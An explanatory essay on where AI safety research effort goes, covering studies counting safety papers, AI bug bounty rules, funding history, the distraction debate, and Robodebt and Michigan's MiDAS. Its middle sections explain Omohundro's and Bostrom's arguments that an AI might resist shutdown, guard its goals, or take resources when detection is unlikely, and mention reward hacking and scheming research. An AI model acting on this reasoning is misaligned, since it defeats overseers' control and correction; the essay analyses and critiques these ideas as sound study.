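Counting papers comes closer to measuring research effort than counting entries in lists does. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The team classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, with the help of a language model.

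They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas they considered high-risk. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors, which reduced the totals to 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. Of these, 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) matched. The table shows five of the eight areas.

| Area | Main search terms | University papers | Company papers |
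|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Hospital, health insurance, clinician | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | Spam, phishing, disinformation, misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | Finance, financial | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | Hallucinations, coding errors, factual error | 28 | 24 |
| Behaviour | Sycophancy, addictive, persuasion, reward hacking | 16 | 6 |

The 4% and 6% are shares of all the generative AI papers, including those on making models faster or cheaper, not of safety research alone. Safety and reliability as a whole accounted for only 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers.

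The search terms are also narrow. A paper on whether chatbots give patients dangerous advice would not count as medical unless it used one of the three terms. The lists contain no words for scams, deepfakes, suicide or self-harm, which all appear in the incident record. Other terms are too broad. For example, "financial" also matches papers on predicting share prices. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were about safety. The true figures could easily be twice as high, though a stricter count could lower them.

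Strauss and colleagues sampled eleven prominent American organisations, which don't represent the whole field, since it also includes Chinese laboratories, European universities and security companies. They left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model, so they missed some of the companies' work. Because they looked only for research on generative AI, their sample contains little about older systems, such as those that governments use to look for benefit fraud.

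Published papers can miss practical work. The team found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which companies routinely use to block harmful requests and replies. Companies probably do work on these filters but publish little of it, which is a problem for outsiders who want to know whether the filters work.

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. One is that companies have good commercial reasons not to advertise the harm their products do. The other is that thinkers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, through their concern with human extinction, led researchers to treat the model itself as the danger and pay less attention to how people use it. The team supports both explanations with examples and history but does not test either.

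Their own numbers fit the commercial explanation fairly well. As a share of output, companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy, which customers pay for, and less than half as much on medicine. Worry about extinction explains less of the 4% and 6%. Most of the papers behind those percentages have nothing to do with safety, so this worry is very unlikely to be why they don't mention hospitals. It may help explain why company safety research concentrates on testing and on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. But alignment also makes a product more useful, so both explanations predict the same pattern.

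A third explanation, which Strauss and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the paper, is that companies can see how people use their products and university researchers mostly cannot. This would explain why universities do only slightly better, even though they have no product to protect.

### The faults companies ask outsiders to report

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find security holes. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the reporting rules of 264 companies that sell AI products to see which faults they wanted to hear about. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI faults.

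They then matched these companies to 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, which means copying a model by asking it many questions, accepted reports of it. Only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, accepted reports of them, as did one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations.

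A quarter of the AI papers at four leading academic security conferences from 2020 to 2024 were about attacks that copy a model or recover its training data. Yet model theft and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) together made up less than 10% of the recorded incidents.

The 41% is a share of incidents and the 5% is a share of companies, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal. Bug bounties exist to find faults that an engineer can reproduce and fix. OpenAI excludes problems with the content of its models' responses because, it says, they are not "standalone vulnerabilities" and usually take substantial research to solve. It accepts reports of these problems through another channel but doesn't pay for them. Another 115 companies say nothing about AI faults and might accept reports of them in practice. The incident record also under-represents security failures,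 because a company can fix a vulnerability without disclosing it and a thief may never be caught.

Piao and colleagues show that a system that pays outsiders, and sometimes gives them legal protection, mostly leaves out the harms that newspapers report most. Someone who finds a way to copy a chatbot is more likely to be paid than someone who finds that it regularly invents criminal records for real people. This does not show that companies ignore harmful output.

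The history of model extraction also shows the risk of following incident counts too closely. Academics published the first such attack in 2016, but no company in the study explicitly invited reports of model extraction until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Researchers who had waited for incidents to accumulate would have started much later.

### What safety papers are about

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how AI research treats racism, is the widest survey so far of what AI researchers study. It used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based only on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics, which deal with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

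Silva and Oduro deliberately used a definition of safety built around advanced models and catastrophe, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. This is narrower than the scope of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which also includes ordinary malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. If vivid scenarios dominated safety research, that should have been visible under a definition like Silva and Oduro's.

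Yet only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) had one of these scenarios as their main topic. Fourteen were about deception and *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Eleven were about testing for dangerous capabilities, two were about controlling systems that might be untrustworthy, and one was about biological risk. By contrast, 72% of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training.

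The figure of 28 understates concern about catastrophe. Each paper could have only one main topic, so a paper on getting weapons advice out of a chatbot might be counted as red-teaming instead. Some researchers study the inside of models because they hope to catch one that is scheming. The count also covers only ten conferences and excludes workshops, preprints and company reports, where a lot of this work appears. Still, it makes it hard to argue that research on takeover or engineered plagues has displaced everything else at the main conferences.

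Few of the safety papers studied recorded harms either. Only 0.8% used evidence from AI systems in public use, 1.1% studied people, and nearly 94% relied on automated scores. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11% of the abstracts, compared with 78% for ethics papers. The typical safety paper at these conferences describes a technique and reports how well it did on a test, rather than focusing on takeover or fraud.

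*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found research on a wide range of risks, contrary to the common view that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. But a review of journals and conferences will miss online forums, where people have discussed extinction for many years. The review recommends that future studies include these forums.

Much also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Silva and Oduro classified most work on bias in language models as ethics, which partly explains why race is nearly absent from the papers they classified as safety. They acknowledge this and also report measures that depend less on the labels. For example, only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm as a safety problem, even though some of them found that safety filters treated speakers of African American English unfairly.

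Other teams defined the categories differently and got quite different totals. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied many of the same conferences and found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers over the period, 2,874 and 2,959. Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many on ethics. The main difference is that Roytburg and Miller counted work on reliable performance and on explaining a model's decisions as safety. Any estimate of safety research's share of the field therefore depends partly on how safety is defined.

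### Whether the two camps read each other

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how separate safety and ethics researchers are from each other. If the people who document harm rarely talk to the people who change how models work, evidence about real harm may not reach those who could act on it.

They looked at who writes papers together and found that 83% of collaborations were within one camp. They chose not to study citations because a citation is an ambiguous sign of influence. A researcher may cite a paper to build on it, to dismiss it or to please a reviewer. Their result shows that the two groups seldom write together, but not whether they read each other's work. The other mapping studies here did not measure citations between the groups either.

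The split also looks milder in some of their other figures. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published a mix of safety and ethics work. The 83% figure seems to exclude these authors or assign each to one camp. Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two fields depends on a few well-connected people, because 58% of the shortest paths between the camps run through the top 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of it comes from the shape of the network.

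Their measure of distance is more convincing. They could link 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers through a chain of up to five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The two groups are further apart than chance would predict, but still connected.

### Gaps that hold up under different methods

Safety research mostly tests models and rarely studies what happens when people use them, and this gap appears however researchers count. Silva and Oduro found it using a narrow definition of safety. Strauss and colleagues used a broad one and estimated that only 15% to 35% of papers on testing dealt seriously with products already in use. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reached a similar conclusion by starting with incidents that involved children. A company can take a general-purpose model that passed the standard tests and sell it as a companion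 for lonely teenagers, a use those tests did not cover.

This finding avoids the worst problem with the other comparisons because it doesn't depend on comparing a share of papers with a share of incidents. It may reflect limited access to data rather than poor judgment by researchers, since anyone can test a model on a public benchmark in a few days, while records of real use are private. But it does mean that there can be a lot of safety research and still very little knowledge of how often products hurt people.

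Harm to users' minds is another gap that seems too large to explain away. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They counted over 2,000 on safety, broadly defined to include fairness and factual accuracy, but only ten on mental health or damage to people's thinking. Two of those were about addiction, and none were about deskilling, the loss of a skill through leaving the work to a machine. Strauss and colleagues, who searched different papers with different terms, found nothing on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Even if the keyword search in *Brainrot* missed nine relevant papers out of ten, the real total would be about 100, or 0.6% of the papers searched.

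Psychologists and doctors publish elsewhere, so this gap in computer science may not exist in research as a whole. It still matters because the people at these conferences design and train the models. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the gap, none of which is fear of extinction, and admit that these rest heavily on their own impressions. Regulation pushes companies to focus on other harms, companies profit little from getting users to spend less time with a product, and university researchers tend to follow the companies. Some harms are also much easier to detect. A program can find a slur in a single reply, but dependence on a chatbot only shows up over weeks of conversation.

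Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified, but the maps of publications can't show whether researchers neglect these problems. Strauss and colleagues searched for phishing and spam but not for fraud or scams. Silva and Oduro sorted safety and ethics papers into 39 topics, none of which was fraud.

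## Machines that seek power, the scenario behind early safety writing and grants

For many years there was no known case of a machine trying to seize power, so the case for worrying about one rested on argument. *Power-seeking* means that an AI system acquires resources or influence because these help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He claimed that any sufficiently advanced system, however its engineers build it, can do harm even if its goal is harmless.

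### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

Omohundro explained the reasoning in a ten-minute conference talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess and which takes the actions most likely to achieve it. If the robot is capable enough, one of those actions is to rewrite its own software. A better algorithm would help in every future game, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself. But a careless change could alter its goal, and it would then spend the rest of its existence on something other than chess. So it needs to know exactly what its goal is before it changes anything.

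It also has a reason to remove contradictions from its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles and burning fuel for nothing. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids every such loss must behave as if it chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of *a* = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome given *a* × value of the outcome)

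The disturbing behaviour follows from this formula. Letting someone change the robot's goal scores badly, because a robot that no longer values chess will play less of it. The robot also has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, since it would then play no chess at all. More computers, energy and matter would let it play more or better chess, and the formula does not include the harm to their previous owners. Omohundro thought that software barriers would not help much, because a clever system would treat them as problems to solve.

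He thought the outcome could be avoided. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he wanted people to design systems more carefully. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument that AI systems would protect themselves to a line about chess that his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends, and complained that very smart people still rejected it.

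### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two claims, which his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought to a much wider audience. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. If so, we can't count on a very intelligent machine being kind. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom named five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

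A modest goal might not stop a machine from seeking power. Suppose a machine only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the machine will keep checking if it isn't penalized for using resources and has no better use for its time.

A calculation shows why the exact goal may not matter much. Suppose a machine can bring about any of ten outcomes if it stays on, and only one if someone switches it off. If its goal is a random ranking of all eleven, the chance that its top choice is among the ten is 10/11, or about 91%. The philosopher Gallow examined the thesis more carefully using decision theory and found it only partly true. With randomly chosen desires, a rational agent leans towards keeping those desires and leaving itself more choices later. But he found no general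 bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

Developers train systems to do what people want, which can include accepting shutdown, rather than giving them random goals. The calculation therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a real system is to resist shutdown. That depends on how well the training works, which is an empirical question.

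Power-seeking also carries risks. Suppose the chess robot could win 1% more games by stealing computers, but there is a 5% chance that its owners would notice and dismantle it. Its expected number of wins would fall to 0.95 × 1.01, or about 96% of what it was, so a rational robot would leave the computers alone. Theft is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 1%. Bostrom made a similar point about agents that lack easy ways to gather resources or face rivals as strong as themselves. If this is right, weak systems might behave well because they can't get away with anything else, and their good behaviour is poor evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

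Another objection is that the chess example makes no sense. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves it searches. More computing power would let the program search further ahead, but resisting someone trying to unplug it is not a chess move. This is true of ordinary chess programs. However, Omohundro defined his robot as a system that acts in the world, so the disagreement was about whether anyone would build such systems. Companies now sell AI agents that run commands on computers, so the objection no longer applies to the most advanced systems.

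### What paperclips leave out

The best-known illustration of this scenario is a machine that turns the world into paperclips. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) first mentions paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal that a superintelligence might have, and later uses them to show what could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake. The machine converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It isn't hostile to people, but it can use the material that they and everything they need are made of.

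The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits Yudkowsky with first mentioning the paperclip example on a mailing list. He has said that in his version, people try to give the machine a sensible goal, but it ends up with one that looks arbitrary to them because of what happens inside it during development. According to the page, many people instead took the example to be about a machine that someone had told to make paperclips, which would suggest that the solution is to give better instructions. Better instructions would not fix the problem Yudkowsky described. Researchers would need some way to find out what goal the machine had actually acquired.

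The story also leaves out most of the steps that decide whether it could happen. It doesn't explain why a system trained on many different tasks would end up with one fixed goal, how it would get control of any factories, or what people, governments and other AI systems would be doing in the meantime. Bostrom dealt with some of this by supposing that AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, leaving little time for anyone to respond. If progress takes years, people have many more chances to notice a problem, though they might still fail to fix it.

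The paperclip paper is also less hostile to superintelligence than its reputation suggests. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with the right goals could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. He concluded that the safest course seemed to be building one with great care, but as soon as possible.

So the example illustrates the two theses but is nearly useless as a forecast. It is also the kind of scenario that Bostrom had told readers to discount because it makes a good story.

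### Who paid for early safety research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the first organisation built around this kind of worry. Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. It soon turned to the dangers, and for most of its history it worked on mathematical questions such as how an agent could trust a smarter version of itself. MIRI was small and depended on donations.

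Larger sums arrived in 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico that January and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then promised $10 million. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, added $1,186,000. FLI received nearly 300 applications and chose 37. It announced about $7 million in awards, although its page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists $6.5 million.

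Fear of disaster clearly helped to raise this money. Fortune (2015) introduced the programme by describing the worries of Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, though it added that they did not have the usual Hollywood disasters in mind. Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority within its work on global catastrophic risks. But Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that the danger of the Terminator scenario is that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Critics made a similar complaint about FLI eight years later.

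The grants themselves covered a wide range of subjects. Sorting 24 of the 37 by their published descriptions gives a rough picture.

| Main subject | Grants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, self-improving systems or the arrival of human-level AI | 6 | Estimating when computers will match the brain |
| Making AI follow human wishes or moral rules | 6 | Learning what people want from their imperfect choices |
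| Reliable or explainable systems | 4 | Acting cautiously in unfamiliar situations |
| Law, jobs, weapons and policy | 6 | Deciding who is liable for harm by autonomous machines |
| Training and education | 2 | A summer programme in applied rationality |

Only a quarter of these grants were directly about the scenario. The second row is harder to judge, because a machine that learns human wishes would be useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. The other 13 grants could also change the proportions.

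The scenario looks more important when measured by money instead of by number of grants. The largest award, more than a fifth of the total, was $1.5 million for a centre on AI strategy and policy. Its description puts it in the policy row, but the centre was led by Bostrom, who had done more than almost anyone to spread the idea of a superintelligence with the wrong goals. A summit on AI and the future of work got $69,000.

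Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the funder liked supporting people with different backgrounds because the field was so young that nobody could be confident which research would matter once AI became dangerous. The funder thought the biggest risk was that the work would turn out to be useless.

Open Philanthropy also had doubts about the process. FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. It thought this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning now underlies almost all leading AI systems, so in hindsight its under-representation may have been a bigger gap than any lack of attention to a particular kind of harm.

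The people involved were also close to one another. Open Philanthropy disclosed that five applicants had links to Bostrom's institute at Oxford, where one of its staff had worked, and that MIRI's director shared a house with two other members of Open Philanthropy's staff. A review panel judged the proposals and the funder published these ties itself, so they aren't evidence of favouritism. But they fit Pachur's finding about the influence of people's social circles.

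### How the money grew

Open Philanthropy soon became the field's main funder. Its later grants were much larger than those in the first FLI round, and most of the money did not go to MIRI.

| Year | Recipient or programme | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | FLI, general support | $100,000 |
| 2016 | MIRI, general support | $500,000 |
| 2016 | A new centre at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, on AI that serves human preferences | About $5.6 million |
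| 2017 | OpenAI, over three years | $30 million |
| 2017 | MIRI, over three years | $3.75 million |
| 2025 | Open call for technical safety research | About $40 million planned |

Of the recipients, MIRI did the work closest to the original scenario, and Open Philanthropy found the impact of that work hard to assess. Before making the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy tried to judge MIRI's research mainly through detailed reviews of individual papers. The grant to OpenAI was eight times as large as the later grant to MIRI, but OpenAI was building advanced AI, so probably not all of that money should count as funding for safety research.

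Stephen McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had by then spent about $336 million on AI safety, around 12% of its total giving. That amount can have a large effect on a small academic field, though it is small for the AI industry.

The 2025 call for proposals alone was about six times the size of FLI's first round. It listed 21 research areas, including ways to get past a model's safety rules, models that pretend to share their developers' aims, and methods for working out what happens inside a model. Several are close to Omohundro's concerns, but researchers could now test them on working systems.

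Governments have also begun to pay for this research. The UK's AI Security Institute started a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had helped raise that to £27 million, and the first 60 projects had received grants. The newer programmes focus more on alignment than FLI's first round did, so funders seem to have focused more on the power-seeking scenario as AI became more capable.

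### Bringing the problem down to a cleaning robot

Some researchers wanted to study accidents without discussing superintelligence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They proposed five problems that researchers could start working on with existing methods, and illustrated them with an imaginary office cleaning robot.

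| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess instead of removing it |
| Limited supervision | Throw away a phone because nobody has time to check each decision |
| Unsafe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Use office cleaning habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

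*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Reward hacking and side effects both come from a badly chosen goal, and the paperclip story starts with one too. A cleaning robot differs from the machine in that story mainly in that researchers can build one and it can't take over the world.

Amodei and colleagues discussed how to stop a system from gaining too much influence. One idea was to penalise a robot for every change to its surroundings, measured as the distance between the present state and the starting state. But this would also give the robot a reason to stop people from making changes, so the penalty could make it interfere more.

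Another idea was to penalise *empowerment*, a measure of how much information the robot's possible actions carry about what happens next. A robot that controls a single switch with two settings has log₂ 2, or one bit, of empowerment, and a robot that controls 20 independent switches has 20 bits. By this measure, switches for 20 decorative lamps count 20 times as much as one switch that cuts off electricity to a million homes. Amodei and colleagues thought a better version might be possible, but the example shows how hard it is to turn a worry about power into something engineers can measure.

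"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came partly from people who worried about catastrophe, although it is sometimes treated as a turn away from them. Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review the FLI grant applications, and two of his coauthors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had received FLI grants. They expected the same problems to become more serious as AI gained more control over the world, so their work on the cleaning robot was partly preparation for stronger systems.

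Replacing superintelligence with a cleaning robot made the research easier to test but did not bring it much closer to the most common recorded harms. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security and fairness but limited their own list to accidents. None of their five problems covers a criminal who uses a working system to cheat someone, which would later account for more than a fifth of recorded incidents.

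### Few incidents of the kind people feared

Ten years after the open letter, very few recorded incidents involved power-seeking. In the January 2025 count by Rao and colleagues, AI pursuing its own goals accounted for under 1% of incidents, or at most eight. It was also uncommon in the researchers' risk lists, where that category and the difficulty of understanding how models work made up about 2.6% of entries combined.

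This low count is only weak evidence against the argument. Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about systems far more capable than those in use before 2025, so they could be right even if no such incidents had happened yet. Their argument can still be tested, because it implies that power-seeking should become more common as systems become more capable and take more actions on their own, unless someone finds a way to prevent it. The behaviour of AI agents since 2025 is therefore a much better test than the earlier record.

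### The charge of distraction

The argument about priorities became much more public in 2023. In March, FLI published another open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited a well-known 2021 critique of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who answered within days. They objected that the letter dwelt on imagined future minds and ignored harm already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the spread of fake media. They argued that this harm came from the choices of people and companies, and that regulators should hold those companies to account.

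In June *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in the journal *Nature*, made a similar case. It argued that talk of extinction helps technology companies, because it presents their products as enormously powerful and lets company leaders dominate the discussion of regulation. It also argued that this talk makes the harm AI already causes harder to regulate.

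These critics made several claims. One is that attention is limited, so worry about extinction leaves less for everything else. Another is about who gets to speak, and it could be true even if total attention grew. A government that invites five chief executives to discuss extinction, but nobody whom an algorithm has wrongly accused, may write poor rules no matter how worried the public is.

The usual reply is that people can care about both loss of control and everyday harms such as fraud, and that some policies help with both. Gebru and her colleagues themselves agreed with parts of the FLI letter, including its call for ways to mark AI-generated media. Rules that make companies test their products and report failures could also help with both problems, but this depends on what the rules cover. California's reporting law, for example, does almost nothing about everyday fraud.

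Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then rated how much various dangers worried them.

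The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harm. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harm than about catastrophe. These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening stories distract people from everyday problems.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about grants and careers. Someone answering a survey can be very worried about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a researcher who spends a year on one can't spend that year on the other. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read some headlines, whereas a research field forms over many years through jobs, friendships and funding.

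Whether one cause took money from another depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Musk said he gave his $10 million because leading AI researchers had called for safety work, and there's little reason to think he would otherwise have spent it on research into biased software. Open Philanthropy's AI grants came from its programme on global catastrophic risks, so if they displaced anything, it was most likely work on other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics. Much of the money from both donors was probably new to research on AI's harms.

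Alignment work seems more likely to displace other research by drawing away people. The number of skilled AI researchers is limited, and a student who joins a well-funded alignment group might otherwise have studied fraud or discrimination, or worked on making AI more powerful. Strauss and colleagues found that leading companies paid less attention to bias over time. The critics would expect this, but commercial pressure could also explain it.

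### Catastrophe without a takeover

Some researchers who take existential risk seriously think the AI takeover scenario has distracted people from other ways an existential catastrophe could happen. They accept that such a catastrophe would matter more than almost anything else, but doubt that it has to be sudden.

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into "bangs", or sudden disasters, and several other types, including "whimpers", in which a civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value. He classed a badly programmed superintelligence as a bang and ranked it fourth in a rough order of probability, behind risks that included nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology. Later writers gave much more attention to superintelligence than to whimpers.

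In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that the study of existential risk had concentrated on hazards, such as an asteroid or a hostile machine, and neglected how vulnerable and exposed societies are. A moderate shock can destroy a society that has lost the ability to cope with it, and in such a case a list of dangerous technologies would miss much of the problem.

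Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied a related idea to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In the *decisive* type, an advanced system causes a catastrophe in one overwhelming event, as in the paperclip story. In the *accumulative* type, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption, weaken institutions over time. These harms make one another worse until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse.

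A simple model shows how small harms could add up to a catastrophe. Suppose that each year AI does *h* units of damage to institutions and society repairs a share *r* of the total. The damage then settles at *h*/*r*. If *h* is 2 and *r* is 20%, it settles at 10. If *r* falls to 4%, it settles at 50, even though AI does no more harm each year than before. Whether the damage becomes catastrophic therefore depends as much on the rate of repair as on the harm AI does each year.

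Nobody has measured either number, and societies have survived a great deal of fraud, propaganda and bad software. The accumulative story also depends on a chain of steps, and being less exciting doesn't make it more likely. It does, however, change what we can learn from everyday incidents. A false accusation by a government computer is weak evidence about the risk of a sudden takeover, but if catastrophe can also build up slowly, it matters whether officials notice the mistake, believe the person who complains and correct it.

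## Government and police software that wrongly accused people

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a computer system, which Australians called Robodebt, to recover social security payments it thought it had overpaid. Officials had more than four years to notice that the system was producing false debts, and many people told them. The system had no goals of its own, and its calculation was simple enough to do by hand.

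### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed pay over longer periods, often a whole year. According to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system divided that pay evenly between the fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference, or the government would treat the average as their real income and demand money back.

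Suppose someone earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when they claim benefits and correctly report no income. Over the year they earn 13 × $1,500, or $19,500, and dividing this by 26 gives $750 a fortnight. Suppose also that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (These benefit rules are invented to keep the sums simple.)

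| Each fortnight | Half-year in work | Half-year on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $1,500 | $0 |
| Pay according to the average | $750 | $750 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due according to the average | None claimed | $275 |

The system would calculate an overpayment of $325 a fortnight, or $4,225 over the 13 fortnights on benefits, although this person owes nothing. Someone who earned $750 every fortnight, claimed benefits for the same half of the year and hid the income would owe that amount. Both people earn the same over the year, so nobody can tell from the annual total which one owes money.

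Justice Bernard Murphy, who wrote the 2021 judgment, thought senior officials should have seen this, because many people on benefits have casual or irregular work. He declared that a debt was invalid if it relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

The Australian government unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected with the demands.

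Other counts are higher. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, and *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021) puts the class action's membership at about 648,000. None of these figures is an error rate, because some people did owe money once officials recalculated their debts properly, sometimes at least as much as the government had taken. The 433,000 people all faced unlawful demands, but an unknown number of them had been overpaid.

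In late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme started, lawyers in the social services department advised that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions later rejected averaging in many cases, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the government kept relying solely on averages until November 2019. In 2020 it cancelled the debts and settled a class action.

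When Murphy approved that settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that those in charge actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then made thousands of documents public, and lawyers used them to argue that senior officials had known this or had not cared. The government settled again before the claim went to trial.

The budget measures that included Robodebt were supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) says the scheme cost the government more than $2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements ($112 million and $548.5 million), so it seems to include about $1 billion that the government demanded but never received. Refunds and settlements alone cost about $1.4 billion. About 125,000 people will share $475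 million from the second settlement.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan had already made a very similar mistake. In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and set penalties. By August 2015 the system had produced roughly 50,000 fraud cases involving about 40,000 people, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The computer made the whole decision in some of these cases, and staff had some involvement in the rest.

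| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of cases | More than 20,000 | 28,000 |
| Reviewed by May 2017 | More than 20,000 | 14,454 |
| Share overturned | 93% | 47.5% |

The 93% comes from a state review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). It applied to decisions the computer made (Associated Press, 2017), though news stories often give it as the error rate for the whole system. If the remaining cases involving staff had the same outcomes as those already reviewed, the state overturned about two thirds of all the accusations.

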